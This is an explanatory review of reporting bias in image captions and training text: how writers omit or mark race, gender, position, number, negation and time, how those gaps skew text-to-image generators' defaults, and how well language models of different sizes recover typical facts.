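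Caption writers in COCO hardly ever mention anyone's race. They leave it out more than 99% of the time even for Black people, but they show a bias by mentioning it eighteen times as often for Black people as for white people. Workers rated 61.0% of the people as lighter-skinned and 8.1% as darker-skinned. If these groups roughly correspond to white and Black people, Black people make up about 12% of the two groups together but receive about 70% of the racial terms.

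LAION's images are also skewed towards white people, which is separate from the skew in its captions. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find and label about 200 million people in an early version of the collection. The software labelled about 28% of them white, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. It couldn't assign a race to more than half. The labels are based only on appearance, and the software matched the reference labels 87.4% of the time on test images. But they can be used to estimate how often each group is pictured, which can't be done by counting words in captions. Earlier researchers had inferred the gender of people in COCO from caption words such as "man" and "woman". Zhao and colleagues' workers could determine the gender in 10,780 images, of which this method had labelled only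 3,591 correctly.

### Why writers mention race

The same pattern appears in other languages. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017) compared English, Dutch and German descriptions of 1,014 Flickr30K images, with five descriptions per image in each language. Writers in all three languages often mentioned that people were Black or Asian. The Dutch and German writers called someone white only to contrast them with a person of another ethnicity in the same image, and the English descriptions had just five exceptions. Writers could still indicate whiteness indirectly, with words such as "blonde".

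Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen suggest three reasons why workers mention ethnicity when describing images. Some people in the images wear traditional dress, such as a kilt, that is meant to show they belong to a group. White people are the majority in all three countries, so workers may treat white as the unmarked case. Workers describing a dull picture may also mention ethnicity to avoid writing a description so general that it might be rejected.

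Anecdotes from other projects support the idea that the unmarked case depends on the writer's surroundings, as it did for the Maidu. Japanese workers describing COCO images, which come mostly from Europe and the United States, used words such as "foreign" and "overseas" so often that the researchers changed the guidelines to forbid them. When English-speaking and Chinese workers described the same photograph of a woman taking a picture, the English speakers called her Asian and the Chinese workers called her middle-aged. Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen report these examples secondhand, without counts.

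In ordinary photographs, clothes and settings differ along with race, so either could prompt a writer to mention it. Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues (2019), in *How Do We Talk About Other People?*, removed those differences. They used 597 portraits of people with neutral expressions, all in the same grey T-shirt against a white background. Workers in the United States and India gave ten words or short phrases for each portrait. The table shows how many of these descriptions included at least one term for race, ethnicity, nationality or religion:

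| Person in the portrait | Workers in the US | Workers in India |
|---|---|---|
| Asian woman | 62% | 62% |
| Asian man | 58% | 51% |
| Black man | 42% | 44% |
| Black woman | 40% | 35% |
| Latina woman | 39% | 29% |
| White man | 39% | 29% |
| Latino man | 31% | 31% |
| White woman | 28% | 30% |

Asian people received such terms more often than every other group, and Black men more often than white people and Latino men. American workers also mentioned race sooner for Asian people. Race was among the very first terms for 15% of Asian men and 12% of Asian women, compared with 5% of white men and 2% of white women. Clothes and settings can't explain these differences. Latino people and Black women did not differ reliably from white people, so the results don't fit a simple division into unmarked white people and marked others.

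The table also supports the idea that workers mention race when they need something to write. These workers had to find ten things to write about a face and a T-shirt, and they used a racial term for White people in about three in ten descriptions, compared with 0.03% of the time in COCO.

The results from India are harder to explain, because workers there mentioned whiteness no more often than workers in the United States did. If people mark whoever is unfamiliar to them, as the Japanese workers seemed to, the Indian workers should have mentioned it more often. They may have written for an imagined American or European reader, but the experiment didn't test this.

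### Positions, numbers, absences and time

Kamath and colleagues used Grice's maxims to predict four kinds of information that captions would lack. The first is position. Someone who sees a cat beside a dog will probably write "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" gives one animal more importance for no reason and leaves unclear whether "left" means the viewer's left or the dog's. The second is number, because counting six cats takes effort and few readers need to know more than "a group of cats". The third is absence, because writers have no reason to mention most things that aren't in the picture, such as parrots. The fourth is what happens before or after the moment shown, which writers seldom mention. If a boy is throwing a ball, it is too obvious to say that the ball will come down, and the writer has no evidence for anything less obvious.

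To test these predictions, Kamath and colleagues searched the text that several models learned from. They looked for "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of" for positions, the numbers from two to ten for counting, "not" and "n't" for negation, and "before" and "after" for time. For each kind of information in each collection, they then checked 100 examples by hand to see how many really expressed it about something visible in the image. "Jeans under $25", for example, did not count as a position. They used the share of genuine examples to scale down the original count. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of texts with a matching word and the second is the estimated percentage of genuine cases:

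| Kind of information | LAION | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 training data | Molmo training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 0.3 → 0.1 | 3.7 → 3.7 | 5.8 → 4.7 | 3.3 → 2.2 |
| Counting | 8.8 → 1.7 | 10.8 → 10.4 | 12.4 → 6.0 | 28.8 → 16.8 |
| Negation | 0.8 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 5.2 → 1.4 | 6.0 → 3.2 |
| Time | 0.9 → 0.2 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 1.7 → 0.6 | 2.9 → 0.3 |

LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo are vision-language models, and their training data includes questions and answers about images as well as captions. The hand check matters most for LAION, where about four in five numbers were not counts of anything in the picture. In COCO, almost all the numbers and position words were real counts and positions, presumably because the workers had been asked to describe a scene.

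An estimated 0.1% of LAION's more than two billion captions, or over two million, describe a position with one of the four phrases. By comparison, the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of all the captions. The smallest estimates are imprecise. About one in eight of LAION's negations was genuine, but that estimate is based on 100 examples and has a margin of error of about six or seven percentage points, so genuine negations could plausibly occur in anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15% of captions.

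The hand check removes false matches but can't add cases that the search missed. Kamath and colleagues left out "on" because it mostly appears in LAION captions in phrases such as "on sale". In COCO, where captions might well say "a cat on a table", leaving it out probably misses many real descriptions of position. A longer list of words gives a very different total. In *Getting it Right*, Chatterjee, Ben Melech Stan and colleagues (2024) searched for eleven words and found them at a combined rate of 21.05% in COCO captions and 6.03% in a sample from LAION. They did not remove false matches, and they counted a caption twice if it contained two of the words.

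Their list also included "large" and "small", which describe size and make up about a third of the COCO total. "Next" accounts for another 6.2 percentage points, but "left" and "right" together account for only 0.6. COCO's writers do mention where things are, but they rarely use words that depend on a point of view, and "next to" doesn't specify which side an object is on.

### What makes an absence worth mentioning

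Negation was also rare in three other counts. *Know "No" Better* (2025) found negations in 0.704% of captions in the early version of LAION, close to the 0.8% in the table before the hand check, and reports that the negation is often unrelated to what the image shows. In *Pragmatic factors in image description*, van Miltenburg, Morante and Elliott (2016) found negations in 0.56% of Flickr30K captions and 0.54% of COCO captions. Their COCO figure is higher than the 0.2% that Kamath and colleagues found because their search included "no", "without" and verbs such as "lack". In the comparison of three languages, 27 of 5,070 English descriptions contained a negation, as did 20 German and 11 Dutch ones.

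Van Miltenburg, Morante and Elliott also read all 892 different sentences that their search found in Flickr30K. More than half mentioned that something was missing, usually something people expect to see. Almost a third of all the sentences were about people without shirts, and another 7% were about people without shoes. One writer mentioned that a woman at a graduation had no cap on, which requires knowing that American graduates usually wear one. Whether to mention an absence is also a matter of judgement, since for 86% of the images with any negation, only one of the five writers used one.

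A mention rate for absences would mean very little, because almost everything is absent from any given photograph and writers necessarily leave out nearly all of it. A low count of negations shows that a model has few examples to learn from, but it doesn't show that writers left out anything a reader would want. A mention rate for positions is more meaningful, because any photograph with two objects in it shows how they are placed.

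### Instructions and model-written captions

The instructions given to caption writers affect what they mention. Molmo's developers asked people to mention the number of objects, and its training data has the highest rate of counting in the table, at 16.8%. COCO's instructions told workers not to describe what might have happened before or after the picture, and only 0.1% of its captions do. But the rate is just 0.2% in LAION, whose writers had no such instruction, so the ban explains little of the omission.

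They also asked for positions, yet Molmo's data describes positions less often than COCO does, at least in the four phrases that Kamath and colleagues searched for. The collections contain different images and different kinds of text, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the instructions. When Kamath and colleagues varied the instructions for a single set of images, the requests clearly made a difference.

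Captions written by a model have similar gaps. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote much of the training data for LLaVA-1.5. It was asked for counts and relative positions but not for negation or time, which are rare in the data, at 1.4% and 0.6%. Before the hand check, counts and positions appear more often than in COCO, but many are wrong, such as a "left of" that should be "right of". After the check, counting falls below COCO's level. Kamath and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 picked up human reporting bias, since it learned mostly from text that people wrote. The data also includes text by people, so GPT-4 isn't its only source, but it shows that having a model write captions doesn't by itself remove the gaps.

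### Which omissions come from typicality?

Typicality affects which values of an attribute people mention. For example, they are more likely to mention a banana's color when it is green than when it is yellow. Effort and relevance mostly affect whether people mention an attribute at all. Typicality can't explain why "left of" and "right of" are both rare, since a cat is not typically on one particular side of a dog. The viewpoint is ambiguous, and readers seldom care which side the cat is on.

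Whether a caption gives a number seems to depend mainly on how much effort counting takes. Kamath and colleagues found that most counts in captions were of two things, and that writers used words such as "several" for larger groups. But they also found fewer images with more than two of the same object, which partly explains the shortage of large numbers.

Both kinds of omission occur with race. Race is irrelevant to most captions, which would explain why COCO's writers leave it out more than 99% of the time for everyone. If they also treat being white as normal, that would explain why they leave it out even more consistently for white people. Typicality also affects whether people mention an absence, since they mention a missing shirt only because they expect a shirt.

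The two kinds of omission cause different problems for a model. A collection of captions can contain millions of colour words and still misrepresent which colours are usual. For "left of", the model has hardly any examples to learn from.

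## How can one habit of omission cause opposite errors in text and in pictures?

Captions that state an attribute accompany a different mix of pictures than captions that omit it. If writers mention a doctor's sex more often for women than for men, women will be overrepresented in the pictures whose captions state it and underrepresented in the rest. A model can therefore show too many women or too few, depending on which captions it learns from.

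Let q be the share of cases that are marked, such as women among all the doctors pictured. Let r_m be the mention rate for marked cases and r_u the mention rate for unmarked ones. The pictures then fall into four groups:

| | Attribute stated | Attribute left out |
|---|---|---|
| Marked cases | q × r_m | q × (1 − r_m) |
| Unmarked cases | (1 − q) × r_u | (1 − q) × (1 − r_u) |

Dividing the upper cell of each column by the lower one gives the odds of a marked case:

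Odds among explicit mentions = q / (1 − q) × r_m / r_u

Odds among bare labels = q / (1 − q) × (1 − r_m) / (1 − r_u)

The true odds of a marked case are q / (1 − q). Among explicit mentions, these odds are multiplied by r_m / r_u, and among bare labels they are multiplied by (1 − r_m) / (1 − r_u). When r_m is higher than r_u, the first factor is above 1 and the second is below 1. A single difference in mention rates therefore makes marked cases too common among explicit mentions and too rare among bare labels.

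A text-only model has no access to a colour that the writer left out, so it learns which colours go with bananas mainly from explicit mentions. An image generator given the prompt "banana" relies more on pictures whose captions say "banana" without a colour. These two sources led to opposite errors in the earlier banana calculation, where green was too common among the colours mentioned and yellow was too common among the bananas called just "banana".

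### An invented example with doctors

As a made-up example, suppose 400 of 1,000 pictures of doctors show women. Caption writers state the sex of 50% of the women and 5% of the men, and otherwise write just "doctor".

| | Sex stated | Just "doctor" | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Men | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| Share of women | 87% | 26% | 40% |

A language model that faithfully reproduced explicit mentions of doctors' gender would produce far too many female doctors, while an image generator that faithfully reproduced pictures labeled only "doctor" would produce too few.

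The 26% figure applies if the generator learns to draw "doctor" only from captions that leave out the sex. Real networks generalize across similar captions, so pictures captioned "female doctor" probably also affect what the generator draws for "doctor". If it gave all the captions equal weight, women would make up 40% of its doctors. With no other influences, the result should fall between 26% and 40%.

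The two errors can also differ greatly in size. The error among explicit mentions depends on the ratio between the mention rates, whereas the error among bare labels depends on how many cases of each kind go unmentioned. The next table keeps women at 40% of the doctors and changes only the mention rates:

| Sex stated for women | Sex stated for men | Women among explicit mentions | Women among bare labels |
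|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 87% | 39% |
| 50% | 5% | 87% | 26% |
| 95% | 50% | 56% | 6% |

When writers rarely mention sex, the bare labels reflect the mix of men and women almost accurately, even if writers mention it ten times as often for women. But when they mention it for nearly every woman and half the men, almost all the remaining bare labels describe men. More thorough captions can therefore make this error worse, unless writers become equally thorough about the unmarked cases.

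### Why captions like COCO's can't explain a white default

COCO's captions rarely mark race, using a racial term for 0.54% of Black people and 0.03% of white people. Among captions with a racial term, the odds that the person is Black rather than white are therefore 18 times higher than in the dataset as a whole. Among captions without one, the odds are multiplied by 0.9946 / 0.9997, or about 0.995, which is a reduction of half a percent.

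The pictures themselves are far more lopsided. Zhao and colleagues found 9.2 times as many COCO images of lighter-skinned people as of darker-skinned people. If the two mention rates applied to these groups, darker-skinned people would make up 9.80% of all the images and 9.76% of those captioned without a racial term. A generator trained on these captions would draw mostly lighter-skinned people, almost entirely because of the imbalance in the pictures.

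Omission alone could produce a strong default only if writers marked everyone outside that default very often. Suppose that 40% of the people in a training collection are not white, but a generator draws white people 96% of the time, roughly as Balestri found for two commercial generators. For omission alone to cause this difference, writers would have to state the race of about 94% of the people who aren't white, even if they never stated it for white people. No measured rate for ordinary captions is close to that. So a strong white default, which *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) also reports for most of the generators it tested, must come mainly from something else.

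This argument is weaker for generators trained on alt text, because people who label pictures for websites may mention race more often than COCO's paid workers do. American workers who described the grey T-shirt portraits mentioned race or a related attribute much more often, for 62% of the Asian women and 28% of the white women. At those rates, omission would roughly halve the odds of an Asian woman among bare labels. That effect would be substantial, but too small to produce a default of 96% from a balanced set of pictures.

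### Gender in Stable Diffusion's training captions

Gender is a better candidate, because captions mention it far more often than race. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) provide the closest direct evidence in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. They studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which are now old but were trained on LAION's public collection of images and captions. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a doctor". They compared these with 500 training images whose captions named the occupation, and used CLIP to classify the people as men or women.

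If women make up 30% of the training images for an occupation and 20% of the generated ones, the model has moved 10 percentage points further from an even split. Seshadri and colleagues call this shift amplification. Amplification averaged 12.57 points for Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the model seemed to exaggerate the imbalances in its training data considerably.

But the captions often stated the person's gender, and the prompts never did. Captions stated it for 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. Women made up 17.6% of the mechanics in the training sample, so by the formulas above they should make up about 33% of the mechanics whose captions state gender and only 9% of the others. A model that drew women 9% of the time for "mechanic" would seem to amplify the imbalance if compared with all the training images of mechanics, but not if compared with only those whose captions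 don't state gender.

Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with different selections of training captions:

| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Those that don't state gender | 8.66 |
| Those worded most like the prompt | 6.76 |
| Those worded most like the prompt that don't state gender | 4.35 |

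About two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappears, but reporting bias explains only part of this drop. Excluding captions that state gender removes 3.9 points if done before matching the wording and 2.4 points if done after, roughly a fifth to a third of the original 12.57. Much of the rest of the drop comes from other differences in wording. For example, a caption that mentions a "president" may be about the president of a company or a basketball team, while Stable Diffusion tends to draw a head of state. Matching the wording may also remove indirect clues to gender, such as "bearded", so the two effects are hard to separate completely.

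The count of captions that state gender also includes names and pronouns, as well as explicit marking such as "female mechanic". A caption such as "Brad Draper, percussion teacher" reveals a man's gender even though the writer didn't choose to point it out. The difference between the rates for women and men still matters for the calculation, whatever the writers' reasons.

When Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points, partly because more than half the captions stated gender and the model drew the stated gender 98.4% of the time. For captions that didn't state gender, amplification was 2.05 points, which is a better guide to how faithfully the model fills in gender when a caption omits it.

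In their opening example, women appear in 25% of the training images of engineers, 40% of those whose captions state gender, 10% of those whose captions don't, and 10% of the generated images. Captions must therefore have stated gender for about 80% of the female engineers and 40% of the male ones. These percentages fit the mechanism perfectly, but the full results fit it less well. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated 10.6% women for one prompt, while the other seven combinations of prompt and model gave between 0% and 2.6%. A survey, *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), still cites the drop from 25% to 10% simply as amplification and doesn't mention the captions.

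The real data on doctors are also more complicated than the invented example. Women made up 40.8% of the doctors in the training sample. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew women 33.7% of the time for "a photo of the face of a doctor", 3.8% for "a portrait photo of a doctor", 14.6% for a doctor smiling and 57.6% for a doctor at work. A single pair of mention rates can't produce such different results, but captions with "portrait" may accompany different pictures from captions with "at work".

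Some results reverse the imbalance in the training data. Women made up 30.2% of the surgeons in the training sample but 82.5% of those generated for "a photo of the face of a surgeon". If writers mark female surgeons as female, as one would expect, omission should have made women rarer. Seshadri and colleagues left such reversals out of their averages because a change from mostly men to mostly women doesn't fit their definition of amplification.

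### The same pictures with different captions

Comparing captions within one collection can't show what a model would have learned from other captions. Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, came closer to a direct test. They further trained copies of an early version of Stable Diffusion on the same million images in the same order, changing only the captions. One copy was trained on the original LAION captions, another on long captions written by a vision-language model, and a third on captions of random length written by the same model. They then generated 100 images for each of 150 occupations and used software to classify gender.

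Men made up 68% of the people in the training images for these occupations, but only 41% of the gendered references in the LAION captions were to men. Relative to how often each gender was pictured, the captions therefore mentioned women's gender about three times as often as men's. The pictures whose captions left gender out should have been more than 68% male, so one would expect the copy trained on LAION captions to draw the most men.

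Before the extra training, the model drew men 52% of the time. The share rose to 62% after training with the LAION captions and to 70% with either kind of model-written caption. Brack and colleagues suggest that the training pictures mainly determine the result, but they found no simple relationship between the two. Men made up less than 30% of the psychologists in the training images but about 80% of those the model generated, possibly because the collection had few psychologists.

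This is evidence against the simplest version of the mechanism, but the test doesn't isolate that mechanism. The LAION captions were also shorter and less accurate, and some had nothing to do with their images, so the model may have learned less about occupations from them and stayed closer to its starting point. A cleaner experiment would change only the words that state gender, adding or deleting them at different rates for women and men. *EvalGIM* (2024) also reports on models trained with different captions for the same images, but it measured the variety of the output rather than the gender or race of the people shown.

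Another of Brack and colleagues' results fits the mechanism better. The copy trained on long captions often generated plain grey backgrounds when the prompt was short, and its pictures for a given prompt were more alike. If long captions describe every interesting background, a caption that mentions none probably goes with a dull one, as in the last row of the table of invented doctors. However, short prompts were also unlike anything in this copy's extra training, which alone might explain the bland pictures.

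### How to tell reporting bias from other causes

At least four other things can produce a skewed default, and several of them can act at once. The most useful experiments change one of them and keep the rest fixed:

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting bias | How often captions state the attribute for each group, with the same pictures | The default changes with the gap between the mention rates |
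| Which pictures exist | The mix of people pictured, with the same mention rates | The default follows the mix, even if no caption mentions the attribute |
| Concentration on the commonest output | The settings for generating images, with the same trained model | The default rate rises or falls with the settings |
| Later tuning | Whether the model has had the tuning, with the same prompts | The default appears or grows only after tuning |
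| Automatic prompt expansion | Whether software rewrites the prompt first, with the same model | The default weakens or disappears without the rewriting |

The supply of pictures matters. Girrbach and colleagues measured how often women appeared in LAION images whose captions contained each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". A straight-line fit to these shares explained about 64% of the variation in how often two versions of Stable Diffusion drew women for the same words. This doesn't show that the models leave the imbalances unchanged, because a model that doubled every imbalance could also fit a straight line perfectly. The measurement also combined captions that stated gender with captions that didn't, so it can't separate picture supply from reporting bias. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the images captioned with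 these words showed people who weren't white.

Models can reproduce the mix of their training pictures quite accurately when no text is involved. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained generators on uncaptioned pictures of celebrity faces and of clothes. For attributes that were clearly present or absent, the share of images with the attribute differed between real and generated pictures by an average of only 0.71 percentage points for faces and 0.98 for clothes. The differences were larger for attributes that are a matter of degree, at 3.25 and 4.73 points, partly because many images fell near the labelling software's cutoff. Diffusion models therefore don't have to exaggerate, and when one does so strongly, the cause is more likely to be the captions, the settings or later tuning.

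One important setting is guidance, which makes pictures match their prompts more closely. At each step, the network works out how to remove noise with the prompt and without it, and the software exaggerates the difference. In a simplified calculation, guidance changes the odds of a man as follows:

Odds after guidance = (odds with the prompt)^(1 + w) / (odds without a prompt)^w

Here w is the strength of the guidance. In the invented example, the 770 pictures captioned just "doctor" contain 2.85 men for every woman. If the model draws equal numbers of men and women without a prompt, a w of 1 squares these odds and reduces the share of women from 26% to 11%. A w of 2 cubes them and reduces the share to 4%. Real generators follow this formula only roughly, but it shows how guidance could turn a moderate skew from omission into a strong default.

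In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) tested settings such as guidance strength and number of steps on trained models, without changing the models. In small models trained on deliberately skewed data, strong guidance made the skew larger than in the training data, while weak guidance with few steps made it smaller. For Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", increasing the number of steps raised the share of pictures that matched the gender stereotype from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the skew was already strong with the fewest steps. Since guidance can amplify a skew from any source, a default that grows with guidance may still have begun with reporting bias.

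Developers also tune generators with reward models, which score images for qualities such as attractiveness or fit to the prompt. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) left the generators unchanged and adjusted the random noise from which each picture starts, to raise the finished picture's score. The prompts didn't mention race or gender. Of the pictures that had shown Black people, software classified more than 80% as showing white people after the adjustment with either of two widely used reward models, HPS and ImageReward. With ImageReward, the classification also changed from female to male in more than 39% of the pictures first classified as female. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that non-white faces commonly became white when researchers tuned a generator of celebrity faces with a third reward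 model, PickScore.

These effects are much larger than the half a percent from COCO's captions, and they occur without any change to the generator's training captions. They show what reward models can do, but not how much commercial developers rely on them. Reward models may also pass on reporting bias, because HPS and PickScore both started as versions of CLIP, which learned from captioned images. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) compares both with the original CLIP, a good way to find out which of their preferences came from the later training.

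Prompt expansion is the easiest cause to check if the service shows its rewritten prompts. If software has changed "a doctor" to "a middle-aged male doctor", the man in the picture is not evidence of how the generator handles "a doctor" alone. Outsiders can seldom run the other tests on a commercial generator because they would need its training captions, its settings or a copy from before the tuning.

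## Do larger models outgrow reporting bias?

Larger models outgrow some reporting bias. By 2022, the largest language models could name the typical colour of most everyday objects, which small models could not. But CLIP-type models got no better at telling "left of" from "right of" as developers added data and computing power. Language models of all sizes also tend to follow writers' habits when they continue a text, even about facts they get right when asked directly.

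Researchers usually measure a model's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The models in the first tests had between a few hundred million and about 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest described below have hundreds of billions.

### Small models, 2020 and 2021

*Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) repeated Gordon and Van Durme's comparisons, such as "murder" against "breathe", using language models instead of word counts. The models gave more realistic estimates than the counts did for common things that people rarely mention, because they could generalise from other text. But they exaggerated the frequency of very rare actions and outcomes even more than their training text did.

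Paik and colleagues had 14 text-only models complete sentences such as "Most bananas are" with one of eleven colours, and for each object they kept the wording that gave the best result. For objects with a single typical colour, the best model, RoBERTa, named that colour 43% of the time. Picking the colour word that most often precedes the object's name in Google Books does about as well, at 44%. For these objects, the models' rankings of the colours had an average correlation of 0.63 with the book counts and 0.40 with people's ratings.

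CLIP can't complete sentences, so Paik and colleagues trained a small extra network to predict an object's colours from a model's internal representation of the object's name. They trained it on 311 objects, and its predictions for other objects correlated with people's ratings at 0.64 for CLIP, 0.55 for RoBERTa and 0.54 for GPT-2. Learning from pictures therefore helped, and Paik and colleagues concluded that text-only training inherently limits what a model can learn about the world.

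### Typical colours in PaLM and GPT-3

A year later, *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested much larger text-only models on the same 521 objects. The prompt was "It is known that most bananas have the color", with the object's name changed for each test. The table shows how often each model ranked the object's most typical colour first. The GPT-3 and PaLM figures are for prompts that began with five worked examples.

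| Source of the answer | Parameters | All objects | Objects with one typical colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts from Google's books | – | 36% | 44% |
| RoBERTa | 335 million | 38% | 43% |
| Smallest GPT-3 | about 350 million | 21% | 20% |
| Largest GPT-3 | about 175 billion | 63% | 82% |
| Smallest PaLM | 8 billion | 44% | 53% |
| Middle PaLM | 62 billion | 58% | 73% |
| Largest PaLM | 540 billion | 65% | 81% |

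The real improvement over RoBERTa is probably larger, because RoBERTa's score uses the best of several wordings for each object. Some of the remaining errors are also debatable. Liu and colleagues discuss ten errors by the largest PaLM. They call only one a clear mistake (red picnic baskets) and attribute the others to ambiguous questions or to how the dataset was built.

The worked examples made a big difference. Without them, the largest PaLM was right about only 53% of the objects with one typical colour. Its rankings of the eleven colours also followed the book counts more closely than people's ratings:

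| Largest model | Examples in the prompt | Correlation with book counts | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3 | Five | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| PaLM | None | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| PaLM | Five | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the results with five examples in the prompt, where the largest models finally matched people better than they matched the books. But without examples, the models' correlation with the book counts rose with every increase in size, in both families. Five examples can't teach a model the colours of hundreds of other objects, so the large models must already have learned them. They seem to have learned writers' habits as well, and the prompt affects which of the two appears in the answer.

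Liu and colleagues also point out that the book counts include only colour words that come shortly before the object's name, so they miss sentences like "bananas turn yellow as they ripen". A large model may be better at remembering such sentences. It may also have learned that a sentence with "most" usually describes something typical. In either case, the typical colours were in the text, even though the phrase "yellow banana" is rare.

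### Facts about what is not so

Hardly anyone writes that lions don't live in the ocean. *Say What You Mean!* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could handle such negative facts. It used 4,000 statements from a common-sense knowledge database, half of them true and half false, each in two tasks. One task asked a yes-or-no question, such as "do lions live in the ocean?" The other gave the model keywords, such as "lion, located at, ocean", and asked for a short factual sentence, so a correct answer here had to include a negation.

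The table shows the results for the false statements, after ten worked examples that included both true and false ones:

| Model | Correctly answered "no" | Included a negation in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters) | 81% | 28% |
| InstructGPT, second version | 85% | 61% |
| InstructGPT, third version | 80% | 74% |
| ChatGPT | 86% | 78% |

The same model could thus answer that lions don't live in the ocean and then write that they do. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of negation in training text and the models' tendency to join words that often occur together. The gap was much smaller for the third version of InstructGPT and for ChatGPT. Chen and colleagues suggest that tuning with human feedback helped, since feedback often involves corrections and denials, but didn't test this. Having the models reason step by step before writing the sentence also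 reduced the problem.

These models are now old, and few people ask for a sentence made from three keywords. But the results show that a model can answer a question correctly and still get the same fact wrong when it writes.

### Improbable and impossible events

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, compared the probabilities that models gave to pairs of sentences differing in one word, rather than asking the models questions. One pair was "The cure for the disease was discovered by the guest" and the same sentence ending in "medication". A guest is unlikely to discover a cure, but a medication can't discover one at all. A model was correct if it gave the possible sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. All 40 models listed in the results were base models, which are trained to continue text but haven't been tuned to work as chatbots.

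| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ("doctor") | Unrelated to the topic ("stamp") | 96% | 100% |
| Typical ("doctor") | Related to the topic ("medication") | 86% | 98% |
| Unusual but related ("patient") | Related ("medication") | 69% | 79% |
| Unusual and unrelated ("guest") | Unrelated ("stamp") | 68% | 85% |
| Unusual and unrelated ("guest") | Related ("medication") | 17% | 43% |

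On the last comparison, every model preferred the impossible sentence in most of the English pairs. The best score on a smaller Mandarin version was exactly 50%. Michaelov and colleagues tested ten models from the Pythia family, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at different stages of training to study the effect of size. Scores on the other comparisons generally rose with training, and the largest models ended with the highest scores. On the "guest" and "medication" comparison, no model scored above chance, and the larger ones tended to get worse as training continued.

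Someone writing about a cure is more likely to mention a medication than a guest. A model that gives "medication" the higher probability may therefore correctly predict what people write, even if it is wrong about what can happen. The problem is broader than reporting bias, because guests who discover cures are rare as well as rarely mentioned. A word's overall frequency also affected the scores. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the largest models would do.

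### What people and models consider typical

Newer and larger models are better judges of everyday events, but they still often disagree with people. In *Hey, guess what*, Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,354 everyday situations, each with a typical and a less typical follow-up. For example, they asked how likely someone who thanks their boss is to mean it, and how likely that person is to be in tears. They asked 330 people in the United States and ten language models, tested in 28 set-ups that differed in how the model gave its answer.

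Chi and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.4, when allowed to reason before answering, scored above 0.4 for both kinds of follow-up (0.43 for typical ones and 0.51 for less typical ones). However, many of the questions were hard to judge. Another language model had suggested most of the follow-ups, and most raters found the typical follow-up likely and the less typical one unlikely in only 36% of the situations that model helped write. Each question had three raters, so some of the disagreement may come from the raters themselves.

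In a second experiment, 575 people judged what someone is generally like after reading a friend's remarks about them. Participants who read "Anahita thanked her boss. And hey, guess what, she meant it!" tended to conclude that Anahita usually doesn't mean it. Without "And hey, guess what", people tended to rate the typical behaviour as slightly more usual for her. This differs from Kravtchenko and Demberg's earlier finding that a plain statement of the obvious can suggest something unusual. Chi and colleagues think the longer stories in that study, which spelled out what was typical, may have prompted the inference.

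When the friend mentioned something unusual, such as Anahita being in tears, people rated it as more typical of her than they otherwise would have. Six of the 28 set-ups reproduced both this effect and the opposite one, in which emphasising a typical event made it seem less typical. Four of the six used larger models that reasoned step by step.

A reader needs this kind of inference to correct for reporting bias, because it involves asking why someone mentioned something. It also requires a sense of what is normal, and models that agreed better with people about typical events tended to make more of the inferences. But the models' judgments of what is normal were unstable. When the same question came with names and a short dialogue, only GPT-5.4 with reasoning kept the same rating for more than 80% of both kinds of event.

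### Should you walk to the car wash?

Users leave obvious things out of their prompts too. Someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away won't add that the car has to get there. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue et al., 2026) reports that Gemini and DeepSeek models recommended walking because the distance was short. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) also tested this question, on six models, and found that the distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as much as the user's goal did.

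Wu and colleagues wrote 1,145 requests that contain a hidden impossibility and distracting numbers, such as a plan to carry water with a slotted spoon. Of the twelve models they tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 avoided it 45.5% of the time, and eight of the others stayed below 30%. These rates don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers kept requests that a strong model had failed and rewrote the ones that were too easy for it.

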